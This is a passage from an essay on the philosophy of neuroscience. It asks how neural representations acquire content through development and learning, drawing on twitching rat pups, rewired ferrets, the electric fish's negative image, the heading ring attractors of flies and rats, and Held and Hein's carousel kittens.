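The timing of feedback also gives a reason to expect learning here. To predict feedback, the cerebellum has to allow for the time it takes to arrive, which is longer for a hindlimb than for a forelimb. These delays keep changing, because a rat triples in size in its first three weeks. Genes could hardly specify the right delay for each limb on each day, but the brain could adjust by continually comparing its commands with their results. Twitching is closer to Piccinini's active learning than retinal waves are, because it involves a body, real commands and real feedback. It still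 lacks signals of value, because no twitch seems to go better or worse for the rat than another. But the forward model can misrepresent a movement by predicting it at the wrong time, and the brain could use the mismatch to correct the model.

In the motor cortex, by contrast, cells track the forelimb before they can guide its movement. Dooley and Blumberg recorded from 757 cells in the part of this area that later helps to control the forelimb. In rats up to ten days old, many cells responded to forelimb twitches, but no cell at any age studied, up to 12 days, fired as a cell causing a movement would be expected to. Electrical stimulation there does not normally move a rat's limbs until the rat is about 35 days old. Dretske described the same order, tracking before use, in the young bird. If content requires guiding behaviour as well as tracking, as Piccinini holds, these cells may not yet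 represent the forelimb.

### Sight through the auditory cortex

Waves and twitches occur in normal animals, so it is hard to tell what their brains inherited from what they learned through incoming signals. In the 1980s and 1990s, Mriganka Sur's group separated the two by rerouting signals from the eye to a part of the brain that normally processes sound.

Surgeons operate just after birth, when a ferret's brain is still very immature. According to *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, they damage one of the usual targets of fibres from the eye and cut the fibres that bring sound to the auditory thalamus. Fibres from the eye then grow into the auditory thalamus, which passes their signals on to the auditory cortex, which the surgeons do not touch.

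In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) found that cells in the rewired auditory cortex responded to lines at particular tilts. As in the visual cortex, cells that responded to similar tilts were grouped in patches, although the arrangement was less orderly. The connections between patches had also come to resemble those of the visual cortex. Ferrets are born about a month before their eyes open, so retinal waves may have begun this change before the animals saw anything.

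These recordings don't show whether the ferrets used the signals to see. If you press gently on a closed eye, you see light, even though only pressure has reached it. This suggests that what we perceive depends on which part of the brain is active. If so, a light that activated the auditory cortex should have seemed like a sound to the ferrets.

Sur's group tested this in ferrets with rewiring on only one side of the brain. Bioprocess Online (2000) reported that the ferrets could get a reward on one side after a light and on the other after a sound. They learned the task with lights processed only by the normal half of the brain. When the experimenters then showed them lights processed only by the rewired half, the ferrets went to the side for lights, and they kept doing so after the experimenters destroyed what was left of the ordinary visual pathway on the rewired side. After the experimenters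 destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets mostly stopped responding correctly to these lights but still responded correctly to sounds. In its account of the research, Georgia State University concludes that the ferrets could "perceive light using their auditory cortex".

The test shows that the ferrets treated the signals as belonging with lights, though not what the experience was like for them. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept this but deny that the auditory cortex took on a new function. They point out that detecting a light does not require cells tuned to tilted lines. The auditory and visual cortex have similar basic circuits, so the auditory cortex may have performed its usual operations on a new input. They doubt that the result would have been the same if the fibres had grown into an area with a different structure, such as the prefrontal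 cortex.

Makin and Krakauer's caution about the tilt-selective cells is reasonable, but the ferrets did more than detect light. Through the rewired pathway they could tell wider stripes from narrower ones, though less finely than through normal vision. And even if the auditory cortex did nothing new, the rest of the brain had to use its output differently. Makin and Krakauer say that an area has a new function only if the rest of the brain interprets it correctly, which is the coordination problem again.

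No ancestor of these ferrets had eyes connected to its auditory cortex, so selection cannot have shaped how that area uses input from the eyes. If the cells' content depended only on what the area did in ancestors, the ferrets would have misrepresented lights as sounds and should have gone to the wrong side. A defender of teleosemantics can reply that selection favoured a cortex that adapts to whatever input it receives, and that the adapted cells have the function of responding to light. This is plausible, but it makes the content depend on the ferret's development as well as its ancestry.

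Sperry's frogs also received signals in the wrong place after surgery, and they went on striking in the wrong direction. The ferrets had the operation at birth and then spent months moving around using both halves of their brains. An object that crossed from one side of the visual field to the other would have activated the normal visual cortex and then the rewired auditory cortex, so the brain could have learned to treat the two signals alike. Feedback from the ferrets' own movements could have had the same effect. The experiments did not separate these possibilities, because no one tested the ferrets before they had any visual experience.

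## The electric fish: predicting the effects of its own commands

The rewired ferrets may have learned to use their new signals by seeing what their own movements did, but the experimenters could not separate a movement from its results. This separation is possible in an African electric fish, whose brain commands an electric pulse several times a second. An experimenter can block the pulse while leaving the command intact, and then supply a different result.

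### The upside-down fly

The idea behind these experiments dates from 1950. A blowfly has a reflex that turns it to follow its surroundings when they rotate. The German researchers Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt wanted to know why this reflex does not turn the fly back when it turns of its own accord, since the scene then sweeps across its eyes in much the same way.

An experiment by von Holst and Mittelstaedt suggests that the fly's brain does not switch the reflex off during voluntary movement. *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) recounts how they twisted a fly's head upside down, which reversed the direction in which the scene moved. Once the fly began to turn in either direction, it kept circling. If the reflex had been off, the reversal should have made no difference to a turning fly.

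Von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed that the brain uses a copy of the command to subtract the expected movement of the scene. Suppose a normal fly turns left, so that the scene moves 1 unit to the right. The brain subtracts the expected 1 unit to the right, which leaves nothing for the reflex to respond to. If the fly's head is upside down, the same turn moves the scene 1 unit to the left. Subtracting the expected 1 unit to the right leaves 2 units to the left, and the reflex makes the fly turn left even faster.

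In the same year, Roger Sperry rotated one eye of a swellfish, covered the other, and saw the same circling. The circling stopped when he removed the part of the tectum that received signals from the rotated eye, but not when he removed other brain areas or the balance organs. Sperry called the motor signal a corollary discharge. Fukutomi and Carlson use his term for any motor signal that affects sensory processing, and reserve "efference copy" for one that subtracts expected input. Neither experiment showed how a brain could come to expect the correct input.

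### A pulse that hides the prey

The elephantnose fish is active at night and emits brief electric pulses from an organ near its tail. It uses the pulses to communicate and to locate objects, which distort the electric field around the fish. A separate set of receptors in its skin detects the faint fields that worms and insects produce.

These receptors also respond to the fish's own pulse, which is much stronger. *Internally Generated Predictions Enhance Neural and Behavioral Detection of Sensory Stimuli* (Enikolopov, Abbott and Sawtell, 2018) reports that each pulse makes their firing rise and fall for 100 to 200 milliseconds, about as long as the usual gap between pulses. The researchers tested how well the firing of a nerve fibre from one receptor revealed an artificial signal resembling prey. One fibre scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.72 when they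 used a computer to subtract the fibre's average response to the pulse. The fibre was therefore carrying information about prey, which a brain could recover by subtraction.

The fish's brain uses a simpler solution in the pathway for communication. Receptors there respond to the fish's own pulse with a single impulse, and a signal linked to the command blocks that impulse by inhibiting the next cell for one or two milliseconds. Bell (1989), in *Sensory Coding and Corollary Discharge Effects in Mormyrid Electric Fish*, explains that this would not work for detecting prey because the block would have to last about 100 milliseconds. The fish often emits more than ten pulses a second, and at that rate the sense would be blocked continuously.

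### An artificial pulse

Curtis Bell found the fish's solution in the early 1980s. The electric organ is a modified muscle, so a drug that paralyses the fish also stops its pulses. The brain keeps issuing the commands, and an electrode near the tail can detect them. Bell recorded from cells in the electrosensory lobe, the part of the hindbrain where the fibres from the receptors end.

At first, the commands had no effect on a typical cell. Bell then delivered an artificial electric pulse after each command, and the cell responded strongly. After about ten minutes, the response had faded. When Bell turned the pulse off, the cell now responded to the command alone, firing more at the moments when the pulse had suppressed it and less when the pulse had excited it. Neuroscientists call this reversed response a *negative image*.

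Fatigue could not explain this, because a tired cell would not start responding to a command that had previously done nothing. Dempsey, Abbott and Sawtell (2019), in *Generalization of learned responses in the mormyrid electrosensory lobe*, also confirmed that after learning, the cells still responded fully to pulses independent of the commands.

When Bell changed the strength, direction, timing or location of the artificial pulse's effect, the negative image changed to match. The image disappeared within minutes once the pulses stopped, but it survived half an hour in which Bell silenced the commands with a local anaesthetic. So the image disappears because the fish issues commands and learns that no pulse follows them, not simply because time passes.

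Enikolopov and colleagues showed that this learning helps the fish find prey. The same cells detected prey-like signals better just after pulses paired with commands than just after identical pulses at other times. Drugs that interfered with the learning made both the cells and the fish worse at detecting these signals.

### How the connections settle

A cell in the lobe receives signals from the skin and from thousands of granule cells, small neurons that fire after a command. Different granule cells fire at different delays, so together they cover the whole period of the receptors' response. In simplified form, the cell's activity V at time t after a command is

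V(t) = s(t) + Σ wᵢgᵢ(t),

where s is the sensory input, gᵢ is the activity of granule cell i, and wᵢ is the strength of its connection.

*Non-Hebbian spike-timing-dependent plasticity in cerebellar circuits* reports that one of these connections weakens if the receiving cell fires within 60 milliseconds after a granule cell's signal arrives, and strengthens otherwise. The reverse happens in a newborn mouse's visual map, where firing together strengthens connections.

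To see how this rule produces a negative image, divide the time after a command into three steps and suppose that one granule cell fires at each step. The receiving cell's resting activity is 10. After each command, every connection gains 5 units of strength and loses half of the cell's activity at its own step:

change in w = 5 − 0.5V.

At rest, the gain and loss are equal, so the connections stay the same. Suppose an artificial pulse raises the activity to 18 at step 1, lowers it to 6 at step 2 and has no effect at step 3. The first connection changes by 5 − 9 = −4, the second by 5 − 3 = +2, and the third by 5 − 5 = 0. At the next command, the same pulse therefore produces activity of 14, 8 and 10.

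| Condition | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command alone, before learning | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| First command with pulse | 18 | 6 | 10 |
| Second command with pulse | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Third command with pulse | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| After many commands with pulse | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| First command after the pulse stops | 2 | 14 | 10 |

The connections end up 8 units weaker, 4 units stronger and unchanged, exactly the opposite of the pulse's effect. If a worm then adds 3 units at step 3, the cell's activity is 13 and the worm stands out. If the pulse stops, the negative image appears, and the same rule begins to remove it. Real connections change far more slowly. In the recordings by Enikolopov and colleagues, the response faded over roughly 2,500 to 5,000 commands.

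Most of the learning takes place in intermediate cells, which inhibit the lobe's output cells. *Continual Learning in a Multi-Layer Network of an Electric Fish* (Muller, Zadina and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 90 per cent of the granule cells' connections go to these intermediate cells. If an intermediate cell cancelled its own input completely, it would have nothing left to pass on, but it produces two kinds of impulse. Broad impulses drive the learning, which evens them out. Narrow impulses, which are much more frequent, carry the negative image to the output cells. The output cells also learn from their own granule connections, which probably fine-tune the result.

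The pulse excites some output cells and inhibits others, so the two groups need opposite negative images. Muller and colleagues traced the fibres of 14 intermediate cells and found that each kind ended mainly in the layer containing the output cells it suited. If these connections were crossed, the negative images would add to the interference instead of removing it, just as swapping the meanings of D and C made the computer program draw false conclusions. The intermediate cells get no feedback about errors in the output cells, so their learning rule could not correct this. Their wiring presumably comes from development.

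### From resting to hunting

A resting fish emits a few pulses a second, but a hunting fish emits up to about 60 (Longtin, 2019, *Learning to generalize*). At the higher rate, the receptors are still responding to one pulse when the next arrives. A fish that had learned only while resting might therefore become unable to sense prey just as it began to hunt.

Dempsey and colleagues used an electrode to make the brain issue commands at rates they chose. They paired commands with artificial pulses at 10 per second for 10 to 20 minutes, then tested the cells at higher rates. After this training, 34 per cent of the response's power remained at 10 per second and 63 per cent at 60 per second. In cells that had also trained at the higher rates, the figures were 36 and 61 per cent. Cells trained only at the low rate therefore reduced the interference at 60 per second about as well as cells trained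 at the higher rates, although neither group removed most of it.

This is harder to explain because granule cells have thresholds, so the effects of successive pulses and commands don't simply add up. Suppose a granule cell needs 10 units of input to fire and each command supplies 6. It stays silent when commands are far apart, but fires when the inputs from two commands overlap. In the researchers' first computer model, effects like this made the subtraction far too large at 60 commands per second.

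They found that the model needed two changes, neither of which was enough alone. One makes every connection drift back towards a baseline strength faster, with a time constant of 10 seconds instead of 1,000. This stops individual connections from becoming very strong or weak to fit details of the input that occur only at the training rate. The other came from recordings of granule cells and the fibres that supply them. The most common fibres fire a burst after each command, and the bursts contain fewer impulses when commands come quickly. The receptors' response also declines during a rapid series of pulses, so the average command signal has roughly the right shape to cancel that response at any command rate.

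The evidence for the second change is stronger. No one has directly observed the drift in the lobe. The researchers also chose each model cell's baseline so that the average command signal would already roughly cancel its input, so the model shows that these mechanisms would be sufficient but not how a real cell could get the right baseline. It also suggests that learning at rest prepares the fish for hunting only because its command signals already vary with pulse rate as its receptors' responses do, a match that the learning rule does not produce.

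Swimming makes prediction harder still, because the electric organ moves with the tail and nearby objects alter the field. Avner Wallach and Nathaniel Sawtell made recordings while fish swam around an object, according to Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute. In these fish, the lobe filtered out self-generated input by combining motor signals from the tail with several kinds of sensory signal.

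### A rule that depends only on timing

Piccinini doubted that a part of the brain could match processing to content, because it would need access to both. The fish's learning rule needs access only to vehicles. Each connection changes according to when the granule cell and the receiving cell fire, regardless of whether a pulse or a worm caused the firing. Yet the lobe learns to remove the effects of the pulse and keep those of the worm.

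This works because, in the fish's surroundings, its own pulse always follows the command after the same short delay, while a worm's field can rise or fall at any point in the cycle. Over thousands of commands, the worm's field therefore strengthens and weakens each connection about equally often. The mechanism also operates while the fish is using its signals, as Fodor required.

The fish's learning supports Piccinini's idea that content and processing can develop together, since the changes that make the negative image match the expected input also make it cancel that input. But this learning involves no signal of value. If an experimenter played a worm's signal after every command, the lobe would presumably learn to cancel it, even though the fish needs that signal to find food. Subtracting whatever the command predicts is useful only because the timing of prey signals is normally unrelated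 to the command. In the pathway for locating objects, the fish needs its response to its own pulse, and Bell describes a fixed command signal there that appears to enhance that response. Natural selection presumably determined which pathway cancels the response to the pulse and which enhances it.

The communication pathway may adjust to changes in the body without this kind of learning. Testosterone lengthens the pulses of males in some species, and the block has to shift to match. Jarzyna and Carlson (2026), summarised in Neuroscience News' *Single Brain Hub Coordinates Sensory Predictions Across Changing Bodies*, traced this shift to one small group of cells in the midbrain. Bell found that hours of pairing with artificial pulses did not alter the block. The hormone may therefore change the pulse and the block separately, without feedback from one to the other.

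In the prey pathway, the artificial pulse worked as well as the fish's own, so the learning requires only that some input reliably follow the command, whether or not it comes from the electric organ. The command did still cause the artificial pulse, through the experimenter's equipment, but the connections receive no information about causes, so the same timing produced by coincidence should have the same effect. Muller and colleagues bypassed the skin by injecting current into an output cell after each command. The cell formed a negative image of the current, though a smaller one than a pulse would have produced. The body normally supplies the correlation between command and input, but this kind of learning can also occur when something else supplies it.

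If the negative image is about anything, it is probably about something proximal. A change in the water's conductivity, or a large surface nearby, alters the receptors' response to the pulse, and the negative image changes too. Piccinini argued that a state represents the flower because the brain has to find what stays constant while the images of the flower vary. The negative image follows the varying input instead of isolating the pulse that causes it.

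On this reading, the image was wrong when Bell turned the pulse off, because it predicted an input that did not come. Unlike Sperry's frogs, the fish corrected its error. But unexpected activity in the lobe can mean either that the prediction was wrong or that a worm is nearby, and one occurrence is not enough to tell which. The lobe passes the activity on to the rest of the brain and also adjusts its connections a little. If it adjusted them too quickly, it would start to cancel the worm's signal. A wiring map published in *Nature* in September 2026 suggests how the fish balances correcting its predictions with detecting prey. According to the Zuckerman Institute's *Electric Fish Keep From Blinding Themselves With These Brain Cells*, the lobe always pairs fast-learning cells with slow-learning ones. The fast cells are more vulnerable to random noise, and the slow ones provide stability.

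### Expectation or subtraction

A sceptic could deny that the negative image represents anything. If you put a bowl on a kitchen scale and press the zero button, the scale subtracts the bowl's weight from later readings. We can explain this without supposing that the scale expects the bowl. Similarly, the learning rule explains why the fish's cells return to their resting activity, and calling the result a prediction seems to add nothing. The brief block in the communication pathway does a similar job, and it would be odd to say that it represents a pulse rather than just stopping a signal.

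Bell, however, calls the modifiable signal "an expectation concerning the sensory consequences of a motor command", and there are good reasons to do so. The signal's pattern over time mirrors that of the input, it occurs even when the input is absent, and it can be too large, too small or late. Intermediate cells produce it and output cells use it, so it has a producer and a consumer in Millikan's sense. Its accuracy also matters to the fish, which is worse at finding prey when the cancellation fails. The kitchen scale's stored weight can be inaccurate too, but only because people want the scale to weigh food, whereas the fish's signal has its function whether or not anyone interprets it.

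These answers are compatible if subtraction is how the output cells use the expectation. A shopkeeper who subtracts a jar's weight is still using a figure for that weight. The stronger objection is that the fish's signal guides behaviour only by making other signals clearer, and no one has shown that the fish can use it for anything except cancelling input. It therefore fits Piccinini's definition of a structural representation only loosely, and its content is at most something like *this much input, at this moment*. The output left after the subtraction is a better candidate for a representation of the outside world, because the fish can use it to find a worm.

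## The heading compass of flies and rats

A walking fly uses signals about its own turning to maintain a signal of its direction when it can see nothing, whereas an electric fish uses copies of its motor commands to cancel an expected signal. Neuroscientists can watch the fly's direction signal move around a ring in its brain and measure how closely it follows the fly's turns.

### One bump on a ring

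The ellipsoid body is a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of a fruit fly's brain. About 50 heading neurons send branches into it, each to its own wedge of the ring. For *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (2015), Seelig and Jayaraman fixed a fly's head under a microscope and let the fly walk on a ball floating on air. When the fly turned the ball, a stripe moved across a curved screen, as a landmark would if the fly were really turning. The fly's heading neurons contained a protein that glows when they are active.

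Only one patch of the ring glowed at a time. This patch, called the *bump*, was about 80 degrees wide and moved around the ring as the fly turned. The bump stayed single and about as wide when the scene was more complicated, whereas activity should have broadened if the ring were a map of what the fly sees. There was still only one bump when the screen showed two identical stripes.

In darkness, the bump kept following the fly's turns, though it gradually drifted away from the fly's actual heading. When the fly stood still in the dark, the bump sometimes faded, then reappeared in the same place when the fly moved again, even after more than 30 seconds.

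Theorists had already described a network that would behave like this, called a *ring attractor*. Each cell excites its neighbours and, through other cells, inhibits those further away. A patch of active cells therefore sustains itself and suppresses any other patch. The patch can settle almost anywhere on the ring, so its position can store a direction.

A second set of neurons moves the bump. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes how these rotation cells combine input from the ring with signals about the speed of turning. One group is more active during left turns and the other during right turns. Stentiford, Knight and colleagues (2024) explain in *Estimating orientation in natural scenes* that the two groups connect back to the ring one step further round, in opposite directions. When the fly turns left, one group excites the cells on one side of the bump more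 strongly, and the bump shifts that way. If the two groups' connections to the ring were swapped, the groups would still respond to the same turns but would move the bump in the opposite direction.

### How fast the bump must turn

Moving in the right direction is not enough, because the bump must also turn as fast as the fly:

bump speed = g × turning speed.

The number g is the *gain*, and it should be 1. If the fly turns through a net angle θ in the dark, the bump moves through gθ and ends up wrong by (1 − g)θ. With g = 0.9, a full turn of 360 degrees moves the bump only 324 degrees, which leaves an error of 36 degrees. Errors from left and right turns cancel, so a fly that turns to one side and back ends up with no error. But a fly that circles in one direction adds another 36 degrees of error with each full turn.

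A ring with a gain of 0.9 could have just as sharp and stable a bump as one with a gain of 1. In the dark, nothing would reveal the mistake, so something must set the gain beforehand. The gain also has to be right at every point on the ring and at every speed, which requires precisely tuned connections.

### Learning in the light what will work in the dark

Vafidis, Owald and colleagues (2022), in *Learning accurate path integration in ring attractor models of the head direction system*, propose that a fly learns this tuning while it can see. Path integration means working out one's direction or position by adding up one's movements. Their simulated network has 60 heading cells, two for each of 30 directions, and 60 rotation cells. The connections from heading cells to rotation cells are fixed, while the connections among heading cells and from rotation cells back to heading cells start at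 random strengths.

Each heading cell has two compartments. The near compartment, close to where the cell's output begins, receives visual input. The far compartment receives signals from other heading cells and from rotation cells. In the light, visual input mostly determines how fast the cell fires, and the voltage in the far compartment amounts to a prediction of that rate. The learning rule compares the two:

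change in connection = η × (actual firing − predicted firing) × incoming signal,

where η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The rule changes only connections to the far compartment, and everything it uses is available inside the cell.

Suppose g is 0.9 and the animal turns left. Visual input moves the bump at the correct speed, but the far compartments predict a bump that lags behind. Cells at the front of the real bump therefore fire more than predicted, which strengthens their connections from the active rotation cells. Cells at the back fire less than predicted, so their connections from the same rotation cells weaken. Next time, the predicted bump moves a little faster. The changes stop when it keeps up with the real bump, and the far compartments can then move the bump by themselves in darkness.

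Visual input can train the network because a distant landmark shifts 90 degrees across an animal's view when the animal turns 90 degrees. The network only has to make its self-motion signals reproduce the effect of the visual signals, and it doesn't need to represent this one-to-one relation. The fish's rule uses a similar comparison to cancel a predictable input, whereas this rule fills in a missing one.

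Learning took about 20 simulated hours. Connections between neighbouring heading cells developed first, because visual input activates neighbours together, and the connections that move the bump developed later. After learning, the gain in darkness was close to 1 for turning speeds up to 500 degrees per second, the range that flies normally use. After a minute in the dark, most errors were under 60 degrees. The bump got stuck when the animal turned more slowly than about 30 degrees per second, and real flies' bumps also fail to follow very slow turns.

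The network could also relearn its gain within three hours when the researchers made the visual scene turn at a quarter, half, one and a half or two times the animal's speed. It could even learn a gain of −1, with vision and self-motion signalling opposite turns. The learning rule therefore matches the gain to how the visual scene turns, which produces a gain of 1 because landmarks normally stay still.

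The finished network's connections closely resemble the fly's, which is some evidence for the model, but similar connections could also develop without learning. The most direct test in flies went against the model. Seelig and Jayaraman exposed flies to scenes that turned too fast or too slowly, and this had almost no effect on the gain in darkness afterwards. Vafidis and colleagues reply that those flies were 8 to 11 days old and that the gain may be adjustable only in younger ones, though no one has tested this. Real flies were also much less accurate than the model. In darkness, the correlation between the bump and the fly's true direction ranged from 0.3 to 0.95, compared with nearly 1 in the simulation. A rough gain may be enough for a fly that can usually see a landmark.

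### Remapping vision in flies

In the model, visual input already reaches the right heading cells. Two studies published together in 2019 show that flies learn these connections too, and keep learning them as adults.

The neurons that bring visual signals to the ring respond to objects in particular positions, but each one's output fibre overlaps with every heading neuron. If all these connections were equally strong, the ring would receive no information about where an object is. Fisher, Lu and colleagues (2019) recorded from single heading neurons and found that an object inhibits a given neuron only when it appears in certain positions (*Sensorimotor experience remaps visual input to a heading-direction network*). The bump tends to settle where this inhibition is weakest.

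Fisher and colleagues let flies walk in a virtual world with one landmark, then for 20 minutes in a world with two identical landmarks on opposite sides, and then with one landmark again. In the two-landmark world, a half-turn brought back the same view, and the bump often crossed one half of the ring twice during a full turn and skipped the other half. Afterwards, in about half the experiments, the bump kept switching between two positions for several minutes or settled in a new one. The visual responses of some heading neurons had also changed, but only in neurons whose activity had varied with the fly's direction in the two-landmark world, so merely seeing that world was not enough to change them.

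Kim, Hermundstad and colleagues (2019), in *Generation of stable heading representations in diverse visual scenes*, chose a new relation between the bump and a visual scene and imposed it on flying flies. They used light to activate heading neurons, which created an artificial bump, and moved it round the ring in step with the scene. After five minutes, they let the fly control the scene again, and its own bump kept the imposed relation. They could also train an inverted map, so that the scene moved the bump in the opposite direction from usual.

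Both teams propose a similar rule. When a visual neuron and a heading neuron are active together, the inhibition between them weakens, so the same view later draws the bump to the same place. *Online learning for orientation estimation during translation in an insect ring attractor network* (Robinson, Norman-Tenazas and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation based on this idea, in which noisy self-motion signals train the visual input. Vafidis and colleagues had done the reverse, using vision to train the self-motion input. If each signal can correct the other, it might seem that both could end up wrong in the same way.

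With g = 0.9 and a visual map compressed by the same factor, the two signals would agree as long as the fly made only small turns from side to side. But after a full turn, the fly would see the original view again with the bump 36 degrees short of where it started. No compression of the map can remove this conflict, because one view cannot go with two positions of a single bump. Seelig and Jayaraman's experiment shows how strong this constraint is. Their screen covered only 270 degrees, but the bump went once round the whole ring as the stripe crossed the screen from end to end.

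More recent work suggests that activity in the ring also reflects how informative the cues are. Basnak, Kutschireiter and Okubo (2025), in *Multimodal cue integration and learning in a neural representation of head direction*, report that more informative cues make a fly's bump narrower and more accurately positioned.

### Recalibrating rats

Rats have heading cells too, though these don't form a visible ring in the brain. The best evidence that experience can change the gain comes from rats' place cells, which signal position. *Recalibration of path integration in hippocampal place cells* describes a 2019 experiment in which rats ran laps inside a dome while the experimenters moved projected landmarks.

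If landmarks move half a lap backward for every lap a rat runs, the rat passes one and a half laps' worth of landmarks, and place cells that follow the landmarks fire as if it had run that far. *Continuous Bump Attractor Networks Require Explicit Error Coding for Gain Recalibration* recounts that after experimenters switched off moving landmarks, the space that the cells marked out remained stretched or compressed, depending on which way the landmarks had moved. The rats had learned a new gain relating their movement to their position, since the cells would have returned at once to one lap per lap if the landmarks had only been overriding the rats' own estimate of their movement.

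A later experiment by the same group, *Closed-loop control and recalibration of place cells by optic flow*, showed that the flow of a moving pattern can also recalibrate the place cells without landmarks. This flow indicates how fast the rat is going but not where it is.

These results concern position, and the heading cells might have behaved differently. *Synchronized path-integration recalibration but distinct landmark-control dynamics* (2025) reports simultaneous recordings from both kinds of cell. While the rats ran, both recalibrated by the same amount. But when a rat stopped and moved its head to look around, its heading cells showed no recalibration. So rats do not seem to use the same gain for every kind of turn. This may be because the landmarks moved only when the rat travelled round the track, so looking around produced no conflict to learn from.

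According to World Wide's summary of a talk, *Population dynamics of the thalamic head direction system during drift and reorientation*, a continuously rotating landmark made the heading signal rotate, and the signal kept rotating after the experimenters removed the landmark. The continued rotation could come from a steady drift added to the bump's speed rather than a change in g.

It is less clear how a rat's brain detects that its gain is wrong. The theoretical paper on bump networks argues that these networks need an explicit error signal. In the fly model, the difference between each cell's two compartments provides that signal. Park, Madhav and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta frequency as a readout of path-integration recalibration*, found a candidate in rats. The frequency of theta, a rhythm in the hippocampus, reflects the difference between the gain that the landmarks impose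 and the gain the rat would use without them. Researchers can therefore measure the error, but this correlation doesn't show that the brain uses theta to change its connections.

### What a position on the ring is about

When a stripe is straight ahead, one fly's bump may be at the top of the ring and another's at the bottom. The relation can also differ between scenes for the same fly. So an experimenter who saw only the bump could not tell which way the fly was facing. The relation varies in other animals too. When researchers replaced the landmarks around mice, most heading cells changed their preferred directions by the same arbitrary angle, according to *Coregistration of heading to visual cues in retrosplenial cortex*. Tanaka and Portugues reported in 2026 that young zebrafish also differ in how landmarks map onto their heading cells, and that this mapping depends on experience.

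The bump's position must also affect where the animal goes. In a talk that World Wide's *Heading* summarises, Ann Hermundstad described circuits in the fly that combine the heading signal with a goal signal. The steering circuits are fixed, but the fly can change the goal. Suppose the bump is at wedge 5 when a fly faces food, and the fly's goal is set to that direction. If we shifted only the bump by 90 degrees, the fly would walk off at a right angle to the food. If we moved the bump and the goal by the same amount round the ring, it would steer as before. Wedge 5 therefore has no meaning of its own, just as neither P nor Q in the kitten's brain had to be the dog cell.

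There is evidence that flies use this circuit. *Coordination through Inhibition* tested freely moving flies on a task that required remembering a direction. Disrupting the part of the circuit that keeps the bump stable impaired the flies differently from disrupting the part that moves it.

The bump's movements can be right or wrong even before a landmark anchors it. Some of Seelig and Jayaraman's flies walked on the ball in the dark without first having seen a scene there. The bump's first position could hardly have been a mistake, but if a fly then turned 90 degrees and its bump moved 81, the bump misrepresented the turn. This suggests that the ring can represent changes of direction before its positions represent particular directions. The ring's layout, sensory input and activity in the dark make it an unusually clear example of a structural representation, although some philosophers doubt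 that even these features give it content.

Once a landmark has anchored the bump, the bump is in error whenever its position corresponds to a direction the fly is not facing. If the error built up in the dark, visual input usually realigns the bump when the landmark reappears. The fly can therefore correct this error, unlike Sperry's frogs, which could not correct their misdirected strikes.

The bump's accuracy is harder to judge when an experimenter moves the landmark. Seelig and Jayaraman made the stripe jump while a fly was walking, and the bump moved to match. Kim and colleagues define heading as the angle of the fly's body in the visual scene, and by that definition the bump was right, but the fly had not turned in the room. Landmarks were useful to its ancestors because they stayed still, so someone who bases content on selection could argue that the moving stripe had fooled the fly.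 The results from the recalibrated rats support this second description. Once their landmarks had gone, there was no scene for their place cells to represent correctly, yet the cells still misrepresented how far the rats had run.

A fly that walks straight past a nearby plant sees the plant's direction change although the fly has not turned. Kim and colleagues think the circuit does not correct for this. In their simulations, however, learning was slow enough that the ring never became anchored to nearby objects, only to distant ones, whose apparent movement consistently matched the fly's turns. Fisher and colleagues add that the relevant visual neurons respond best to isolated objects such as the sun, which stays in the same direction however far a fly walks. Learning thus selects the part of the visual input that changes only when the animal turns, and so ties the bump to a direction in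 the world. This is a version of Piccinini's answer to the problem of distality.

### How much of the ring is innate

The ring's basic layout probably comes from inherited development. In *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model of the Entire Protocerebral Bridge*, Kakaria and de Bivort (2017) simulated 60 neurons using a catalogue of the cells' shapes. They gave all the connections between any two types of cell the same strength. Across a wide range of connection strengths, the network produced a single bump that persisted without input and settled on one of two competing landmarks. The network needed no learning to do this, although a bump that persists can still turn at the wrong speed.

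The same pattern of connections repeats all the way round the ring, so a few genetic instructions could cover every wedge. This weakens Vafidis and colleagues' argument that genes could not easily specify all the precise connections that a gain of 1 requires. Learning would still help correct irregularities between individual cells, which development cannot entirely avoid.

Flies and rats have working compasses early in life. Fisher and colleagues made many of their recordings from flies that had emerged from the pupa less than a day before, whereas the learning model needed about 20 hours to learn. Rat pups have mature-looking heading cells the first time they explore outside the nest. But both the flies and the pups could see, and no one measured how well their compasses worked in the dark.

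Zebrafish larvae provide stronger evidence that the compass does not need constant visual training. In *Neural dynamics and architecture of the heading direction circuit in zebrafish*, larvae with their heads held still made swimming movements, and their heading signal followed the intended turns without any visual feedback. Changing how far the scene moved with each turn did not affect the signal. The researchers think that copies of motor commands drive it. The larvae could still have learned their gain earlier, while swimming freely in the light.

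The learning model predicts that if a fly grows up without visual input or any other external cue to its direction, its bump should turn at the wrong speed in the dark. If the bump turns at the right speed anyway, natural selection has set the gain, and the fly needs experience only to link the ring to the landmarks around it.

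## Kittens and mice raised without control over what they see

An animal raised in the dark lacks both visual input and the experience of changing that input by moving. To isolate the effect of that experience, an experimenter has to let an animal see but take away its control over what it sees. Richard Held and Alan Hein did this with kittens in *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963).

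### Two kittens on a carousel

Held and Hein used ten pairs of kittens. Each pair spent three hours a day inside a striped drum, at opposite ends of a bar that turned on a central post. One kitten walked in a harness. The other rode in a small box that kept it from walking, though it could move its head. Whenever the walking kitten went forward or turned, the bar moved its partner the same way. Both kittens saw nearly the same stripes slide past, but only the walking kitten produced that motion by its own steps.

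The experimenters then tested three responses. A normal kitten stretches out its forepaws when someone lowers it towards a table, blinks when something rushes at its face, and avoids the deep side of a *visual cliff*. The cliff is a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just beneath one half and far beneath the other.

In a 1965 article, Held wrote that the walking kittens showed these responses after an average of about 30 hours in the apparatus, while the carried kittens paired with them did not after the same time. On the cliff, the walking kittens always stepped down on the shallow side, while the carried kittens chose the deep side about as often as the shallow side. The carried kittens could see, since their eyes followed moving objects. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, they also passed the tests.

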